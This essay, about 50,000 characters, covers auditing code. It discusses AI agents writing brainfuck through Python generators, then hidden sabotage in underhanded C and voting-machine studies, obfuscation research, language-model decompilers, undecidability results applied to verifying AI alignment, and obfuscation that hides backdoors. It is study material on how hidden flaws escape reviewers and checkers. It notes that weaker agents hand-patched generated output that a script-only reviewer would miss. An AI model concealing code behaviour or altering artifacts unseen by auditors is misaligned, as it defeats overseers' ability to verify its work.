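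Suppose the programmer moves `tax` to cell 40 by changing the 1 in the generator's first line to 40. The brainfuck output grows from 19 characters to 245, nearly all of them arrows. A reviewer comparing the two versions of the generator would see one changed number, but would have to count arrows in the brainfuck to find out that the calculation is the same.

The agents' libraries have more layers. They store a large number as a row of cells with one decimal digit each, plus a cell for the sign. Functions for reading, comparing, adding and printing such numbers build on simpler ones for moving and copying cells. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus's first generator for the sum problem passed only two of the six tests because it couldn't handle large or negative numbers. Opus fixed this by rewriting the generator and did not edit the brainfuck directly. It later reused its method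 for the greatest common divisor to find the least common multiple of two numbers.

### Testing whether the generators mattered

Sharma and colleagues also had the two strongest agents write brainfuck directly, without generators. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64. The researchers enforced the rule by removing the agents' command line, which has uses besides running generators, so part of the drop may have another cause. The choice of Python made little difference to GPT-5.4 xhigh, which solved 77 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with generators written in Rust. Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

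These results suggest that a shortage of brainfuck in the training data does not fully explain the earlier scores. GPT-5.4 xhigh had the same training in both studies. In the first, it seems to have mainly lacked a way to keep track of the pointer and the cells, which Python provided in the second. But an agent writing the code directly solved 29 problems, compared with five for the model without tools, so other features of the agent set-up probably helped too.

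A further experiment gave three weaker agents help based on what the strong ones had done. Some got only written advice: write a generator, store numbers as decimal digits, test thoroughly and fix the generator instead of its output. Others got the advice plus a small library of working Python code. For brainfuck, the library contained functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to any of the problems. The table gives the number of brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

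| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet did as well as Opus had done alone. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently needed a generator whose basic parts already worked, not just the knowledge that a generator would help. Even working parts didn't help Haiku much. The result also means that a strong agent can pass on a capability through ordinary Python files, since a weaker agent can use the library to produce brainfuck it couldn't have written alone.

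### What an auditor can read

The 24,500-byte program for adding two numbers is about as unreadable as brainfuck gets, but a Python script with named cells and functions generated it. An auditor who has the script can read that instead. Running the script again and comparing its output with the submitted file, character by character, would confirm that the script generates that file. This check requires no understanding of brainfuck, and it gives developers a reason to keep the script.

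The comparison would also catch later changes to the output. Sharma and colleagues report that weaker agents sometimes wrote a generator and then patched the generated brainfuck by hand. A reviewer who read only the script would miss such a patch.

A generator takes more work to audit than a C program. Someone reviewing C usually relies on a compiler that many other people have used and tested, whereas an agent's generator combines the program with a new translator, and both can contain mistakes. If the function that copies a cell is wrong, every program that uses it may be wrong too. But a careful review of the library also helps in auditing every program built with it. The experiment did not examine any of this, since it judged programs only by their test results and did not have people review the generators. The tasks also gave the agents no reason to conceal what a program did, so the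 experiment does not show whether generators would stay readable if an agent had such a reason.

When generators were forbidden, GPT-5.4 xhigh and Opus each solved about a third of the problems by writing brainfuck directly, which left no generator to inspect. An agent can explain in words how such a program works, and the explanation may be correct, but a reviewer can't run it to see whether it produces the same program. The reviewer has to check the explanation against the brainfuck itself.

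### Other languages and later models

The evidence for generators comes from brainfuck and Befunge-98, where the researchers compared agents with and without them. In Whitespace, Opus built a generator before attempting the first problem, which makes sense because the language has no visible characters. In Shakespeare, whose programs consist of stilted English sentences, strong agents could write programs directly, and generators did not become the main method. The problems were also small, like those in an introductory programming course. Writing larger programs directly would presumably be even harder, but the researchers did not test this.

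More capable models have come out since these experiments. If a later model could write long brainfuck programs directly and reliably, it would no longer need a generator, and there might be no readable version to keep. A generator script of a few hundred lines would still be quicker to write and much easier to correct than tens of thousands of brainfuck commands.

Higher scores on the same 80 problems would not show which method a later model used. An auditor would learn more from the files an agent leaves behind, because they show whether the program had a readable source. Higher scores would also be harder to interpret, because the problems and their test cases are public and may have entered the training data. Sharma and Chopra planned a first update for November 1, 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and possibly another language, such as Malbolge.

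## What it means for a person to audit a program

An auditor who has the Python generator for a brainfuck program can read the Python instead. How much this helps depends on whether the auditor wants to follow the program, understand it, or certify it. Following a program means working out what each step does on a particular input. Understanding it means knowing what it does on every input. Certifying it means giving good grounds for believing it has a stated property, such as never deleting a file.

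Someone who can read code line by line may not understand it, or may understand it and still not notice that it does something it shouldn't. Experiments with human reviewers show that these failures are common, even when the code is short and clear. An auditor can also sometimes certify a program without being able to follow it.

### Following, understanding and certifying the adder

The brainfuck adder `,>,[<+>-]<.` is small enough for a person to do all three. A reader can follow it on the inputs 2 and 3 by tracing the tape until the program outputs 5, but that trace doesn't cover any other input. Understanding the program takes a general argument. Each pass of the loop moves one unit from the second cell to the first, so the inputs a and b leave a + b in the first cell. But a cell holds at most 255, so the output is the remainder of a + b after division by 256. For example, the inputs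 200 and 100 give 44.

"Every input" includes input that ends early, which brainfuck implementations handle differently. If the adder receives only one number, some implementations output that number unchanged. Others read the missing byte as 255, so the sum wraps around and the output is one less than the number. Someone who understands the program under one interpreter can therefore be wrong about it under another.

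To certify that the program adds correctly, an auditor can give the general argument or have a computer try all 65,536 pairs of inputs. An auditor can establish some other properties just by confirming that a single character is absent, even in a file of several hundred megabytes that nobody could follow. Brainfuck's only output command is the full stop, so a program without one never outputs anything. A program without a comma, the input command, does the same thing every time, so a single run of the "Hello World!" program shows everything it will ever do. A program without brackets always stops, because it executes each command once.

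Such checks work in one direction only. The program `[.]` contains a full stop but outputs nothing, because the first cell is zero and the computer skips the loop. An auditor who finds a full stop still has to work out whether the computer ever runs it.

### A clear program with a hidden flaw

The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write C code that looks as clear and trustworthy as possible but does something malicious. The 2015 task concerned nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to confirm that a warhead contains real plutonium, so they measure its gamma-ray spectrum, a list of counts at different energies. The full spectrum would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so a program compares it with a reference spectrum and outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a comparison that worked in ordinary use but accepted a fake under conditions that the inspected country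 could arrange.

XcottCraver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries. About a third relied on "not a number", a special value that a computer produces for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison with this value comes out false. One entry ended with this line:

```
return (correlation < threshold ? 0 : 1);
```

The program answers no if the similarity score is below the threshold and yes otherwise. An undefined score isn't below the threshold, so the program answers yes. Another entry checked for infinite values with the function `isinf` but in one place left out the first letter and called `sinf`, a valid function that calculates a sine.

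The winner, Linus Åkesson, needed only about 60 lines and used a standard method of comparing spectra. The flaw comes from `float_t`, the name of a number type. Åkesson's own header file (a file of shared definitions) defines it as an eight-byte number, but C's standard mathematics header usually defines it as a four-byte number. One file of the program uses the first definition and another uses the second, so the main function passes eight-byte numbers to a comparison function that takes four-byte ones.

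The comparison function therefore reads each count as two numbers. One is always zero, which does no harm. The other is a distorted count, because the two formats use different numbers of bits to store a number's magnitude. Counts of 10, 100 and 1,000 become about 2.6, 3.4 and 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The function also stops halfway through the spectrum, because it is written for a list that takes up half as much memory. A country could leave a little plutonium in a fake warhead and add another material that shows up only in the half that the function doesn't read. The fake would then pass both the comparison and an earlier check on total energy.

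A reviewer can follow every line of this program, and each file is correct on its own. But the reviewer can still misunderstand the program by reasonably assuming that a name means the same thing throughout. Neither file contains both definitions, so reading one file alone doesn't reveal the mistake. A reviewer who relied on this assumption to certify the program would be approving a detector that accepts fakes.

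The contest proves that such programs can exist, but it does not measure how often reviewers would miss them. The judges knew every entry contained a flaw, and each contestant explained it in a separate file. The rules also gave extra points for flaws that could pass as honest mistakes, so a reviewer who found one might still not know whether it was deliberate.

### How many flaws reviewers find

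Pairs of students in a graduate security course at Rice University spent two weeks hiding flaws in a demonstration voting machine, which was about 2,000 lines of clean, well-commented Java. Each pair then had one week to audit the versions of two other pairs. They knew the original program but were not allowed to compare the files mechanically.

Two pairs audited each version. At least one pair found the sabotage in all cases but one, and both pairs found it in about two-thirds of cases. In the remaining case, both pairs missed an extra start-up option that disrupted communication with the voting terminals.

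In other cases, auditors noticed suspicious code without working out its effect. One pair of saboteurs changed how the program decided whether two candidates were the same person. If one name was the beginning of another, as with "Jo Smith" and "Jo Smithson", one candidate received the votes of both and the other disappeared from the results. The auditors found the change but did not realise what it did to the count, though a bug in the sabotage may have made the effect harder to work out.

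The students had advantages that auditors of real voting machines lack, since the program was small and they had already worked with it. A commercial Diebold voting machine at the time ran on more than 50,000 lines of code. But the students were fitting the audit around their other courses.

Ordinary mistakes are also easy to miss. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. Developers who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the differences between developers may partly reflect how willing they were to report a suspected problem.

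Pvote, a voting program by Ka-Ping Yee, was a more favourable case for reviewers because Yee kept it to 460 lines of Python and designed it to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. As an experiment, Yee and David Wagner then added a flaw and asked expert reviewers to look for it. Wagner later released the flawed version as a public puzzle. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces the puzzle and the original conditions.

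The reviewers knew that a particular 100-line region contained at least one bug. They had a document explaining in detail why the unmodified program should be secure, and they could question the programmers. Because the experiment was about sabotage by insiders, Yee warned them to treat the programmers as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the programmers promised to answer truthfully when the reviewers could in principle check the answer themselves, such as when they asked how Python behaves. They made no such promise about anything else, including what the code was meant to do.

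The flaw also had to go undetected in the usual test before an election, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Wagner's message does not give the original reviewers' results, so we can't infer from it how often experts succeed. It does show how much help the organisers thought a fair test required, even for a program this short. Reviewers of ordinary software usually do not know whether there is a flaw, let alone which 100 lines contain it.

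### Rebuilding arithmetic from brainfuck

Brainfuck's small set of commands makes it hard for people to read but fairly easy for tools to analyse. An optimising compiler tries to speed up a program by identifying what groups of commands do together and replacing them with faster equivalents. The same analysis can turn brainfuck back into recognisable arithmetic.

Replacing the loop `[-]` with an instruction that sets the cell to zero, as highghlow's interpreter does, is one case of a general method for loops that contain only arithmetic and pointer movements:

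1. Merge repeated commands, so that `+++` becomes "add 3" and `>>` becomes "move two cells right".
2. Add up what a single pass of the loop does to each cell.
3. Check that the pointer ends the pass where it started and that the loop's own cell has gone down by exactly one.

If the check succeeds, the number of passes equals the starting value of the loop's cell. Call that value n. If each pass adds d to some other cell, the whole loop adds n × d to it. In the following table, x is the loop's own cell and y and z are the next two cells to the right:

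| Loop | Effect of one pass | Effect of the whole loop |
|---|---|---|
| `[-]` | x falls by 1 | x = 0 |
| `[->+<]` | x falls by 1, y rises by 1 | y = y + x, then x = 0 |
| `[->+++<]` | x falls by 1, y rises by 3 | y = y + 3x, then x = 0 |
| `[->+>+<<]` | x falls by 1, y and z rise by 1 | y = y + x, z = z + x, then x = 0 |

The last loop is the first half of a copy. Following it with `>>[-<<+>>]` moves the contents of z back into x. If y and z both start at zero, the two loops together copy x into y and leave x with its original value.

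The same method works on `>[<+>>+<-]>[<+>-]<<`, the brainfuck translation of the C statement `total = total + tax;`. Cell a holds `total`, b holds `tax` and c is a spare. If the compiler can determine that c starts at zero, it can reduce the two loops to a = a + b.

If c had started at 4, b would finish 4 too high, so the compiler can drop c only after proving from the earlier code that c must be zero at this point.

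Other loops look like familiar idioms but behave differently. The loop `[--]` subtracts two on each pass. It sets a cell to zero if the cell holds an even number, but an odd number skips past zero and wraps round to 255, so the loop never ends. A tool that treated `[--]` as x = 0 would be wrong for half of all possible values.

The method fails at searching loops such as `[>]`, after which a compiler, like a human reader, may be unable to determine which cell the pointer is on. A compiler can therefore turn a program translated into brainfuck back into simple assignments if it uses fixed cells, but a program that searches along the tape for its data may remain obscure, even though a person may find the two equally unreadable.

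None of this is necessary if the auditor has the source. Without it, an auditor can still fully understand small fragments, and a tool can work out what thousands of fragments in a long program do. But even if the tool is right about every fragment, the auditor still has a long program with no names or headings to show which parts belong together.

### How people cope with obfuscated code

Obfuscation is rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. It is common in commercial software. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) classified 56.3% of a sample of 1,000 Android apps as obfuscated. Companies use it to deter copying and cheating, so researchers have tested it mostly by asking people to act as attackers.

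*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students at four universities. The students worked on two Java programs of a little over 1,000 lines each, a car-racing game and a chat program. In some tasks they had to answer a question about the code, such as how wide the entrance to the refuelling area was. In others they had to make a change that a cheat might want, such as a car that never runs out of fuel.

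Two of the experiments compared the clear code with a version in which a tool had replaced the meaningful names with random ones:

| Group and measure | Clear code | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Master's students in Trento: correct answers | 11 of 18 | 8 of 20 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 7.4 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
| Successful changes | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 |
| PhD students in Turin: correct answers | 23 of 38 | 27 of 44 |
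| Average time for a correct answer | 4.8 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Successful changes | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 |

Without the names, students took about two and a half times as long to answer correctly, but they did not give significantly fewer correct answers. Both groups did make fewer successful changes. A student can answer a question about one number after finding the right line, but changing a program safely requires knowing what else depends on that line.

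A third experiment tested opaque predicates, which are conditions that always come out the same way but look as if they could go either way. The obfuscator uses them to add branches of useless code that never runs. The programs roughly tripled in length, but students answered 19 of 28 questions about them correctly, against 20 of 32 for clear code. They also completed 22 of 28 changes, against 21 of 32, although the changes took longer. The students could run the programs, which may have helped them ignore the code that never ran. At least in these programs, meaningful names helped readers more than shorter code did.

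Combining techniques can have a larger effect. In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) gave 152 master's students obfuscated versions of three small C programs. The versions used control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into blocks and puts them all inside one loop, where a variable determines which block runs next, so the code no longer appears in the order it runs. One version also used opaque predicates to disguise that variable.

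When the researchers applied both versions to the same program, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were just over a third of those with the disguised version alone and less than a fifth of those with the plain version alone. The students who succeeded took only about six minutes, or 14%, longer on average. Success rates ranged from about 33% to 88% across the nine combinations of program and technique.

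Regano and colleagues also found that each extra thousand lines of code cut the odds of success by a factor of nearly 24. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which tripling a program's length made little difference. But the longer programs in the newer experiment were also more heavily obfuscated, which may explain part of the apparent effect of length.

Hiding a program's data can matter as much as hiding the order of its steps. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016) tested a method that merges several variables into one. Students attacking the resulting C programs succeeded one sixth as often in a given time.

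The reader's skill probably makes a large difference too. The PhD students in Turin completed 24 of 40 changes to code with random names. Bachelor's students in London, working on the same two programs, completed none of 17 changes to code with random names and 2 of 21 changes to code with opaque predicates. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so experience may not be the only reason for the gap.

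All of these experiments used students, small programs and short sessions, and professionals with better tools and several weeks would presumably do better. But the success rates measure how well people can find something in obfuscated code, and an auditor may have to establish that something is absent, which is harder. An attacker who wants to cheat in the racing game only needs to find the few lines that use up fuel, while an auditor certifying that the chat program never sends a private message to a third person has to account for every line that could send anything.

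### Language models as decompilers

When a compiler turns C into machine code, it usually discards variable names, comments and much of the visible structure. Conventional decompilers use fixed rules to rebuild source code from what is left, and their output is often stilted. Language models can produce code that looks much more like something a person wrote.

The reported success rates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. The easiest test is whether a compiler accepts the recovered code without repairs, which *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) calls recompilability. A stricter test is whether the code also runs. The test that matters most to an auditor is whether the code behaves the same as the original on every input.

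On the first test, *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026) reports results for 34 functions from real projects in Dart, a language for writing apps. A small model trained for the purpose produced code that compiled for 50% of the functions on the first attempt and 79.4% within five. Without that training, the same model reached 64.7% within five attempts, but with so few functions the difference could be due to chance.

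*LLM4CodeRE* (2026) reports that 86% of the programs recovered by its best system both compiled and ran, compared with 48% for LLM4Decompile, an earlier specialised model, and 15% for DeepSeek. In *CoDe-R*, Zhang and Li (2026) report the first model with only 1.3 billion weights to exceed 50% on a standard set of decompilation problems. They attribute many failures to "logical hallucinations", passages that look plausible but do not match what the original program does. These three papers used different test programs, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the systems. The models in the first and last are small, and larger ones may do considerably better.

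None of these figures is the probability that a recovered program behaves the same as the original. Suppose a model correctly recognises the brainfuck fragment for a = a + b and writes it as a C statement with int variables. The statement compiles and runs, and both versions give 7 for 5 and 2. For 200 and 100, the C version gives 300, but the brainfuck version gives 44 because its 8-bit cell wraps round. An auditor who read only the C version would wrongly conclude that the total can exceed 255.

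Models that look directly for flaws in disguised code can also rely on its surface features. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested language models on hardware designs with security flaws, before and after obfuscation that left the designs' behaviour unchanged. In one test, full obfuscation reduced the share of flaws that a model detected from 83.3% to 54.3%. Accuracy, which also accounts for false alarms, fell from 67.2% to 15.5%. According to the paper, the models had largely been looking for differences between the flawed design and the original. Obfuscation added many harmless differences, which the models also reported as flaws.

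This resembles the advantage the Rice students had from knowing the original voting program. Comparing a program with a known good version is a sensible way to find sabotage, but it requires having one, and it becomes much less useful once somebody has rewritten the whole program.

### What a translation cannot restore

After a tool replaces `total` and `tax` with random names, no trace of the originals remains in the program. A person or a language model can suggest new names from context. If a program calculates b as 20% of a and then adds it to a, `tax` is a reasonable guess for b, but the program would be identical if b were a tip or a delivery charge.

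A wrongly guessed name can do more harm than no name, because readers use names to decide what they don't need to check. Åkesson's `float_t` worked this way. If a decompiler labelled a function `check_password` when it also accepted a second, fixed password, the name would steer the auditor away from the backdoor. Recovered names are best treated as unverified notes on the program.

A program's purpose is also missing from its code. Even a perfect translation of the brainfuck adder would not show whether its input should be raw numbers or typed digits, so an auditor could not tell whether the program is faulty. To decide whether behaviour is wrong, an auditor needs a specification from outside the program that states exactly what the program must and must not do.

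An auditor who reads a translation also has to ask whether it is faithful. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) notes that most decompilers based on language models write the whole source in a single pass. It instead lets the model revise its answer over several rounds of feedback. Conventional decompilers make mistakes too. *SoK* (2026), a review of how reliably language models recover source code, cites Bin2Wrong, a tool that searches for semantic errors in the C code that decompilers produce.

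The most direct check is to run the original and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results. For the two-byte adder, a computer can test every possible input in well under a second. For most programs it can test only a sample, which is unlikely to reveal behaviour that someone has hidden. Suppose a login program has a backdoor password of eight lower-case letters, and the translation leaves it out. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so a million random attempts have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of revealing the difference. No method can determine for every pair of programs whether the two behave the same, although a proof is possible for many pairs.

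### The question the reviewer is asked

Whether people can audit a piece of code depends on the program, the reader, the available tools and the question being asked, as well as the language. A reader may need only a second to tell whether a brainfuck program ever outputs anything, but an expert who can read every line of a C program may still be unable to tell whether it is safe to use in an arms inspection.

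The question also affects what reviewers look for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on when they review code. Only 9 mentioned security, although 105 of the developers worked on software where security mattered. When then asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have thought it too obvious to mention, but the gap suggests that many reviews do not include a deliberate search for vulnerabilities.

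*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment that tested the effect of asking reviewers directly about a vulnerability. Its 146 participants reviewed a code change with a well-known kind of vulnerability, in which the program used outside input without checking it first. In one version, it accepted a whole number without checking that the number was within sensible limits. The code participants could see was enough to find the flaw and to see how an attacker could use it.

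After the review, the researchers told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it without new code or better tools, but another 60 still did not.

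## What no reviewer or tool can check in general

More time or better tools might have helped the reviewers who missed the flaw even on a second look. But for other questions about programs, no method gives the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved the first such result in 1936, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended it to nearly everything an auditor might want to know about what a program does. Recent papers apply both results to AI, and some claim more than the theorems support.

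### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. A program that is still running after a week may stop later or run forever.

Suppose someone writes a Python function `halts` that accepts any program, always gives an answer and is always right. Someone else can then write this:

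```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` answers yes, `contrary` enters an endless loop. If `halts` answers no, `contrary` stops at once. Both answers are wrong, so nobody can write such a function. (The trick works in any Turing-complete language, because a programmer can always write a program that reconstructs its own text.)

A team of reviewers following a written procedure is also carrying out a mechanical method, so the proof covers them too. Whether it covers human insight in general is disputed. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that people can recognise truths that no machine can prove. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) summarises a central objection, which is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

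### Rice's theorem

A semantic property is a property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

The proof turns each such question into the halting problem. Suppose the property is "deletes the user's files", and let P be any program and x any input:

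```python
def suspect():
    simulate(P, x)
    delete_files()
```

The first line runs P on x inside a simulation, where P can't delete anything real. The computer reaches the second line only if P halts. So `suspect` deletes files if P halts on x, and otherwise deletes nothing. A tool that could always tell whether a program deletes files would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for programs that send a password or move money.

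If you remove every full stop, the output command, from a brainfuck program and add one at the very end, the new program outputs a byte exactly when the original halts, because removing output commands doesn't affect halting. No tool can tell, for every brainfuck program, whether it halts, so no tool can tell whether it ever outputs anything. A tool can still check that a program contains no full stop, because that depends only on the program's text.

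### Why brainfuck is no worse than Python

If someone had a perfect checker for Python, they could check a brainfuck program by translating it into Python. They could likewise use a perfect brainfuck checker on Python programs translated into brainfuck. Neither checker exists, and any question that is undecidable for programs in a Turing tarpit is also undecidable for programs in ordinary languages.

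Some of the hard cases are also very easy to read:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
delete_files()
```

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Given unlimited memory, this program deletes files if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true. A beginner can follow each line, but nobody can certify the program as harmless without proving the conjecture.

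### What finite memory changes

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them. The usual brainfuck tape, for example, has about 10^72,247 possible states, and counting the positions of the pointer and the current command adds only a few digits to that number. A program that reads no input and runs for more steps than there are states must have returned to an earlier state. It will then repeat itself forever, because the same state always leads to the same next step. A tool can therefore run the program for that many steps and check whether it has stopped.

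This works in practice only for tiny tapes. Three cells have about 16.8 million states, which a laptop can go through in a moment. Ten cells have about 1.2 × 10^24 states, and a program that went through all of them would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

A tool can check whether a program on a finite computer is stuck in a loop using roughly twice the program's memory. It runs two copies of the program, one at half speed, and if the program is in a loop, the copies will eventually be in the same state at the same moment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) is therefore too pessimistic about memory when it argues that checking any finite computer requires a much bigger one, which would in turn need a bigger one to check it. The real obstacle is time, as Melo and colleagues also point out. They suggest designing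 systems so that a full check takes something like 2^80 steps, not 2^1,000,000.

The difficulty remains even when the question is only whether a program stops within a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs a checker on itself. If the checker returns the answer that the program will not stop within a million steps, the program stops immediately. Otherwise it loops forever. A checker that returned that answer quickly would be wrong, so an accurate one has to use nearly all of the million steps or return "don't know". Yet a person who assumes the checker is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within the limit.

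### Applying the theorems to AI

Melo and colleagues define alignment through a judge, a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They then ask whether a verifier could determine, for any AI system, whether all its outputs are acceptable. They show that none can by constructing a relative of `contrary`, a system that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on itself and produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned". They acknowledge that this restates established theorems. They conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards.

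Panigrahy and Sharan allow the checker to answer "don't know", which is more realistic. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and capable of human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

The proof also resembles `contrary`. An accurate checker has to abstain on a program that would do the opposite of its verdict. The program then stops at once, which anyone who trusts the checker can work out in advance, even though the checker can't. The same holds for checking whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, provided that the checker always finishes and does nothing harmful itself. Retraining the checker on such a program doesn't help, because someone can write another program aimed at the new version.

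The result is correct, but it depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning, under which a single contrived program is enough to disqualify a system. The person's advantage also comes entirely from the assumption that the checker is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, the person's proof may be wrong too. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a checker could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

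Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the strongest claims, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. In one part, replying to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite memory helps less than it seems. A tool can in principle check one fixed finite machine by exhaustive search, though this may take impossibly long. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no tool can check a property across all finite machines at once.

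In Brainfuck, for example, a tool can in principle determine whether a program reaches its last command on a tape of a given length, but no tool can determine for every program whether there is some length at which it does. A program that halts on an endless tape uses only finitely many cells, so it also halts on a long enough finite tape, which makes this question equivalent to the halting problem. This limit matters less to an auditor who knows which computer the code will run on.

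Gumbau Mezquita proves that no tool can always predict whether the next version of a system that rewrites its own code will still be safe. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. For example, a program could add one more prime number to the list it prints at every update and change nothing else. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but a short argument would be enough to prove that no version will ever delete a file. The theorem rules out a tool that handles every self-modifying program, but it does not rule out a proof about this one.

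For any checker that looks only at a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and passes every system that behaves correctly on them, Gumbau Mezquita shows how to build a system that passes but misbehaves on every other input. The backdoor password that random testing almost never finds is a mild case of this. The result does not apply to a checker that reads the code.

### Certifying one program at a time

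Turing's and Rice's theorems concern a single method that has to work for every program. They don't prevent anyone from certifying a particular program. For example, there is a proof that the brainfuck adder works for all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

A tool that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it does answer. This is often good enough for an auditor, who can reject whatever the tool fails to certify. Some rejected programs will be harmless, such as `[.]` if the tool rejects anything with a full stop. But a programmer who wants approval can rewrite the program until the tool accepts it, so the auditor doesn't have to deal with every possible program.

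Melo and colleagues recommend building systems only from parts proven to have a given property, combined by operations that preserve it. For example, if each loop in a language runs for a number of passes fixed before it starts, every program in that language stops, and so does any sequence of such programs. Nobody has to check each of these infinitely many programs. However, this restriction means the language is no longer Turing-complete, so some programs cannot be written in it.

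A property that holds for each part of a program may not hold for the whole. Two routines that never write to a file still never write to one when a program runs them in turn. But two payment routines that each stay within a daily limit of 1,000 euros may together spend 2,000 in a day. So in addition to a proof that each part has the property, there must be a proof that combining the parts preserves it.

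Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that removes the need to verify the system itself. A judge checks each output before release, and a harmless standard reply replaces any output it rejects. This guarantees that every released output passes the judge, provided that the system always finishes and somebody can write the judge. The second condition is a problem when the output is itself a program, because Rice's theorem implies that no judge can accept all harmless programs and reject all harmful ones. A judge that never accepts a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

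### Obfuscation with mathematical guarantees

Rice's theorem doesn't show how common the hard cases are. Cryptographers try to produce them on purpose, and their methods are a harder test for auditors than brainfuck is. Translation into brainfuck or `mov` instructions follows fixed rules, so a tool can look for the patterns it leaves, as Kirsch and colleagues did. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues) states that the traditional obfuscation tools carry no formal security guarantees and that people have eventually broken them all.

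The ideal would be black-box obfuscation, where someone with the obfuscated code could learn from it only what they could learn by sending inputs to the program and looking at the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) explains the core of the argument, which is that someone who has a program's code can at least run the program on that code.

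Suppose a program holds a secret password and a secret reply. It outputs the reply when its input is the password. When its input is another program, it runs that program on the password and reveals both secrets if the result is the reply. Someone who can only send inputs has almost no chance of guessing a long password, and has no program to submit that would return the reply. But someone who has the code can submit it to itself and learn both secrets. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the scrambled code still returns the reply when given the password.

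This does not rule out black-box obfuscation for particular kinds of program. Cryptographers have achieved it for a few simple ones, including programs that accept exactly one input.

Indistinguishability obfuscation has a weaker aim. If two programs of the same length behave identically on every input, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Take two brainfuck adders:

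```
,>,[<+>-]<.>
,>,<[->+<]>.
```

The first is the familiar adder with an arrow added at the end so that both programs are the same length, and the second collects the sum in the other cell. The two programs always output the same sum, so their obfuscated versions should look alike. The guarantee hides how a program works, but reviewers can still test what it does.

A backdoor changes what a program does, even if only for one input, so the definition does not directly cover backdoors. But the definition still protects some of them. Suppose a login program stores the SHA-256 fingerprint of a 128-bit password and lets in anyone whose password matches, and that exactly one password does. Suppose also that an auditor had a tool that could tell the obfuscated version of this program from the obfuscated version of a clean program of the same length.

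Anyone could use that tool to find the password:

1. List all possible passwords in order and write a third program that has the backdoor only for the first half of the list.
2. If the secret password is in that half, the third program behaves exactly like the one with the backdoor. If not, it behaves exactly like the clean one.
3. Obfuscate the third program and apply the tool. By the definition, the result must look like the obfuscated version of whichever program it matches, so the tool's verdict shows which half contains the password.
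4. Divide that half in two and repeat.

After about 128 rounds, only one password is left. But recovering a password from its fingerprint is supposed to be infeasible, so the auditor's tool can't exist if the obfuscation and the fingerprint are both secure. A reviewer would have seen a suspicious comparison with a fixed number in the original code, but after obfuscation not even an expert with the best tools could tell that it was there.

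Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first general candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013. Other researchers then broke many of the early versions. Canetti and colleagues credit 2020 work by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai with the first constructions whose security follows from relatively well understood assumptions.

All of these are still far too slow to use. Vitalik (2026) estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method, diamond iO, is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions, and it was also infeasible in July 2026. An attacker hiding a backdoor today must use weaker methods, which carry no such guarantee.

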